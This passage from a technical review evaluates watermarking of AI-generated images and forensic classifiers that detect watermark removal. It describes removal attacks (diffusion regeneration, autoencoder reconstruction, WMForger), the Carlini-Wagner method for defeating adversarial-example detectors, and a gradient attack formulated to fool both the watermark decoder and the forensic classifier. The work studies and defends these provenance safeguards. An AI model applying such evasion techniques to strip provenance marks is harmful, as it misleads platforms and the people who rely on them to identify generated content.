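where ε is a small probability of failure. It is unforgeable if an attacker who has the public key, and can have any pictures marked on request, has at most a probability of ε of producing a new picture that the detector accepts. Permitted changes to the requested pictures don't count as new.

Unforgeability therefore covers an attacker with complete access to the detector. The robustness condition is weaker because it fixes the change T before the keys are drawn, so it doesn't cover a change that an evader optimises using the public key.

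Gowal and colleagues also list public detection through cryptographic signatures as future work, which they expect to require longer messages. SynthID-O carries 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image, while a signature in Ed25519, a widely used compact format, takes 512 bits.

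## Detecting that an image has been perturbed

A provider that can't stop attackers from erasing its watermark may still be able to tell that someone has erased it. If the watermark detector finds no mark, the platform runs a second network, called a forensic classifier, to look for traces that removal methods leave in the pixels, such as faint high-frequency noise or the smoothing of an autoencoder. A provider can add the classifier to a scheme already in use without changing the encoder or decoder. The two-sided detector, which flags images with suspiciously few matching bits, is a simple check of the same kind.

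### Ten detectors of adversarial examples

Researchers tried detection on image classifiers first. By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and several groups tried to detect and reject such images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors and defeated all of them.

Three of the ten used a second neural network. One caught 98% of adversarial images of handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. To fool both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. The ordinary classes keep their logits Z₁ to Z_N, and the extra class gets the value

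(z + 1) · max(Z₁, …, Z_N)

where z is the second network's logit, which is positive if that network considers the image adversarial. The extra class then normally wins when z is positive and loses when z is negative, so a standard search for a chosen ordinary class also evades the second network. The search succeeded on every image, and the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

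The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the outputs disagreed. The first attack on it failed for 60% of the images because the measure of disagreement used probabilities, which gave badly scaled gradients. A loss on the logits, averaged over many random versions of the network, raised the success rate to 98%. With the detector in place, the perturbations to small photographs were about five times as large but still invisible.

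Another detector relied on a quirk of its test images, which were pictures of handwritten digits. Such pictures nearly always have black borders, and the perturbations brightened the border pixels slightly. On photographs, the difference between normal and adversarial images disappeared. A forensic classifier could also come to rely on a quirk of its data if its clean and attacked images differ in some way unrelated to the attack.

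Carlini and Wagner found that the least effective kind of detector was a second neural network trained to detect adversarial examples. They recommended that researchers always report how many attacks a detector catches at a false-positive rate of 1%, since a detector can have high overall accuracy and still raise many false alarms.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

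Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to doubt such detectors. Take a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Anyone who has such a system can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

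1. The attacker submits an image x̂ that lies within ε/2 of x. If the system returns a label for x̂, the new classifier uses it. The label is right, because x̂ is also within ε of x.
2. If the system rejects x̂, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts. At least one exists, namely x itself.
3. Any image that the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label is right too.

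The search would take far too much computation for a neural network, so this isn't a practical defence. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does. A claim of robust detection at ε should therefore be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at ε/2. He examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One claim implied 75% accuracy on small photographs at a perturbation budget where the best known classifier reached 30%. This is probably because most of these detectors had been tested only against weak attacks.

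An attacker who subtracted the watermark exactly from a finished picture would recover the original photograph, which the forensic classifier has to accept, so the result would pass both checks.

In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) prove that an attacker doesn't need to recover the exact original image to avoid detection. They divide an image into content that the attacker must keep and fine detail that the attacker may replace. If the new detail stays within the distortion budget and varies exactly as it does in clean images with the same content, the attacked images have the same distribution as clean ones, and no classifier can distinguish them better than chance. They don't know how to build such a method for real generators, so the proof doesn't settle how detectable existing removal methods are.

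### Four removal methods and one forensic classifier

Evennou and Kijak (2026), in *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, marked 5,000 photographs from COCO with VideoSeal and again with TrustMark, at about 40 decibels. They then attacked all 10,000 marked images with four methods:

- DiffPure regenerates the image with a diffusion model.
- SANA-VAE compresses and reconstructs the image with an autoencoder.
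- CtrlRegen regenerates the image with a diffusion model that receives extra information about its content and layout.
- WMForger is the image-preference method of Souček and colleagues.

One network learned to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, which included both the originals and the images that were marked but not attacked. Evennou and Kijak kept all versions of a photograph in the same data split, so that no version of a test photograph appeared in training. They set the thresholds using separate COCO photographs.

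| Removal method | Watermark | Images that lost the mark | Caught at 1 false positive in 100 | Caught at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | TrustMark | 98.1% | 67.5% | 25.3% |
| DiffPure | VideoSeal | 83.3% | 68.8% | 25.4% |
| SANA-VAE | TrustMark | 78.9% | 89.9% | 40.3% |
| SANA-VAE | VideoSeal | 100% | 86.5% | 34.2% |
| CtrlRegen | TrustMark | 97.8% | 88.8% | 42.7% |
| CtrlRegen | VideoSeal | 100% | 86.5% | 36.9% |
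| WMForger | TrustMark | 97.6% | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| WMForger | VideoSeal | 100% | 99.8% | 80.1% |

At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the classifier missed more than half of the images from three of the four removal methods tested. In their abstract, Evennou and Kijak claim "state-of-the-art detection rates" for all four methods at this false positive rate. They also say that no earlier system exists for a direct comparison, so the claim means little more than that their classifier is the first.

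They also conclude that no current method removes the mark, preserves quality and avoids detection at once. Their figures for DiffPure against TrustMark come close to a counterexample. The attack erased the mark from 98.1% of the images, and 74.7% escaped the forensic classifier at the stricter threshold. If both rates are for the same set of images, at least 72.8% lost the mark and escaped detection. DiffPure also scored best of the four methods on a measure of perceptual similarity.

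#### Removal methods left out of training

Evennou and Kijak repeated the training four times, each time leaving out one removal method, and reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The classifier scores each image and flags those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more attacked images but also flags more clean ones. The ROC curve plots the share of attacked images caught against the share of clean images flagged at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

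The mean AUC was 0.998 for methods included in training. When one method was left out, the AUC on that method averaged 0.902: 0.988 for WMForger, 0.985 for CtrlRegen, 0.868 for SANA-VAE and 0.767 for DiffPure. The lower figures are probably more realistic, because an attacker can choose a method unknown to the platform.

A classifier with an AUC close to 1 can still perform poorly at a strict threshold. Suppose it gives its highest scores to 2 in every 1,000 clean images and ranks all attacked images above the other 998. Its AUC is 0.998, but at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 it catches no attacked images. Goonatilake and Ateniese measured a similar effect with UnMarker, a removal method that optimises the pixels directly. After JPEG compression at quality 85, their classifier's AUC was still 0.994, but the share of attacked images it caught at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 had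 dropped from 98% to 28%. Evennou and Kijak likewise found AUCs above 0.98 after compression, blur and resizing, but a platform can't work out from these how many attacks it would catch at a usable threshold.

#### Attacks missing from the test

None of the four methods uses the gradients of the decoder under attack. They left images at 24 to 30 decibels, so they changed the pictures several times as much as the watermarks had. Gesny and Giboulot evaded VideoSeal and TrustMark with white-box perturbations near 60 decibels, which change a typical pixel value about 30 times less than DiffPure or WMForger did. The forensic classifier also first shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which could erase much of a perturbation that faint. The experiment is therefore evidence about regeneration and similar methods, but provides little evidence about the smallest adversarial perturbations.

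An attacker could also replace one watermark with another. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) proposes adding a second watermark as a general way to suppress the first. Evennou and Kijak trained their network to classify images with a VideoSeal or TrustMark watermark as clean, so it might well classify the resulting image as clean too.

### Fooling both networks

With a forensic classifier in place, an attacker has to fool two networks. Someone with the weights of both could

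minimise L(D(x + δ), t) + λ·s(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where t is a random message, s is the forensic classifier's logit and λ weighs the two goals. In the linear model of a 256-bit decoder, adding one equally distant logit to the 98 that an evader already has to move would increase the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation by only half a per cent. Real networks aren't linear, and the perturbation may itself raise s, so the true increase could be much larger.

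Evennou and Kijak didn't test an adaptive attack, but they acknowledge that one could evade their classifier, even through queries alone, and they advise platforms to keep its weights private and restrict access. The classifier scores images from 0 to 1, and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 required a threshold of 0.9999, so an attacked image that scores 0.999 passes as clean.

Goonatilake and Ateniese did optimise against a forensic classifier. They first trained a separate network for each of six removal methods, and each network caught at least 99% of the attacked images at a false-positive rate of about 1%. These detection rates are higher than Evennou and Kijak's, but each network had to recognise only one known method and saw images at their full 512 by 512 pixels. In a test of 750 images from five of the methods, only one image lost its watermark, kept acceptable quality and escaped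 the classifier.

Goonatilake and Ateniese then took 6,000 images from CtrlRegen+, a version of CtrlRegen, and ran 60 steps of projected gradient descent against the classifier trained on that method, with a budget of 8/255. After the attack, 99.97% of the images scored below 0.5 and so counted as clean. A new classifier trained on these perturbed images separated them from clean ones with an AUC of 1.000. When they attacked the new classifier and its successors in the same way, at most 1.4% of the images evaded detection.

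This last result probably overstates how robust the retrained classifiers are, perhaps because the search was too weak. Two of the detectors defeated in 2017 were also networks trained on adversarial examples, and evading them took perturbations only about 10% larger. Goonatilake and Ateniese also didn't check whether the perturbed images still carried their watermarks, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it is to fool both networks at once.

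They came closer to answering that question by testing an attacker who had access to neither network. This attacker made many small random edits to each image and used two surrogate forensic classifiers to choose among the results. The attack removed the watermark from 26 of 30 images, but the real forensic classifier caught all 26. The other four escaped the classifier but kept their watermarks. The sample is small, and the search had no feedback on whether the watermark was gone.

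Retraining gives the platform one advantage, because it can recheck a published picture with a newer classifier after the attacker can no longer alter it. But before retraining, the platform needs examples of the new attack or has to guess what it looks like.

### False accusations and innocent edits

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a platform that checks a million unmarked, unattacked images will wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. Suppose it also receives 1,000 images from which someone has removed a watermark with DiffPure. The classifier catches about 250 of these, so four out of five flags are wrong. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100, it catches about 675 but also wrongly flags about 10,000 of the unattacked images.

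Evennou and Kijak discuss this problem and suggest that, for mass screening, the classifier be used only to select images for a closer look. They consider it better suited to monitoring a few prominent accounts. At 500 images a day, the stricter threshold would produce a false alarm about once every two days.

These calculations assume that the platform's images resemble the COCO photographs used to set the threshold, but people also crop, sharpen, compress and retouch their pictures. In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise 23 kinds of processing, with 100 processed images for each kind. At a false-positive rate of 1%, these networks detected 83% to 88% of the processed images on average, depending on the image size and on whether the comparison images carried watermarks. But 12 of the 23 kinds were ordinary signal or geometric operations, and an image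 counted as attacked even if the operation had left its watermark intact, so the networks could also flag pictures that people had merely edited.

Editing with a diffusion model is even harder to distinguish from an attack, since regeneration attacks use the same kind of model. *Editing Away the Evidence* describes a user who chooses a popular editor and a plausible instruction partly because the edit might weaken the watermark. Another user could give the same instruction with no such motive and get the same picture. Evennou and Kijak's classifier flagged only 1 of 1,000 images generated from scratch with Flux, which suggests that it isn't simply detecting generated images. That result may not apply to edited photographs, because the editor has to encode and reconstruct an existing picture, as several removal methods do.

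Goonatilake and Ateniese tested milder versions of this processing, such as regeneration with very little noise, and counted every flag as a false positive. At a score threshold of 0.5, their classifiers flagged between 0.4% and 4.0% of the images, depending on the method. The highest rate would produce 40,000 false alarms per million such images.

Correctly detecting that an image has been perturbed doesn't prove that it ever had a watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese show this for watermarks that nobody can detect without the secret key. If a removal method doesn't use the key, its outputs for marked and comparable unmarked images must be indistinguishable. Otherwise, the method could be used to detect the watermark without the key. A photographer who ran an unmarked picture through the same software would therefore be as likely to be accused as someone who had removed a watermark.
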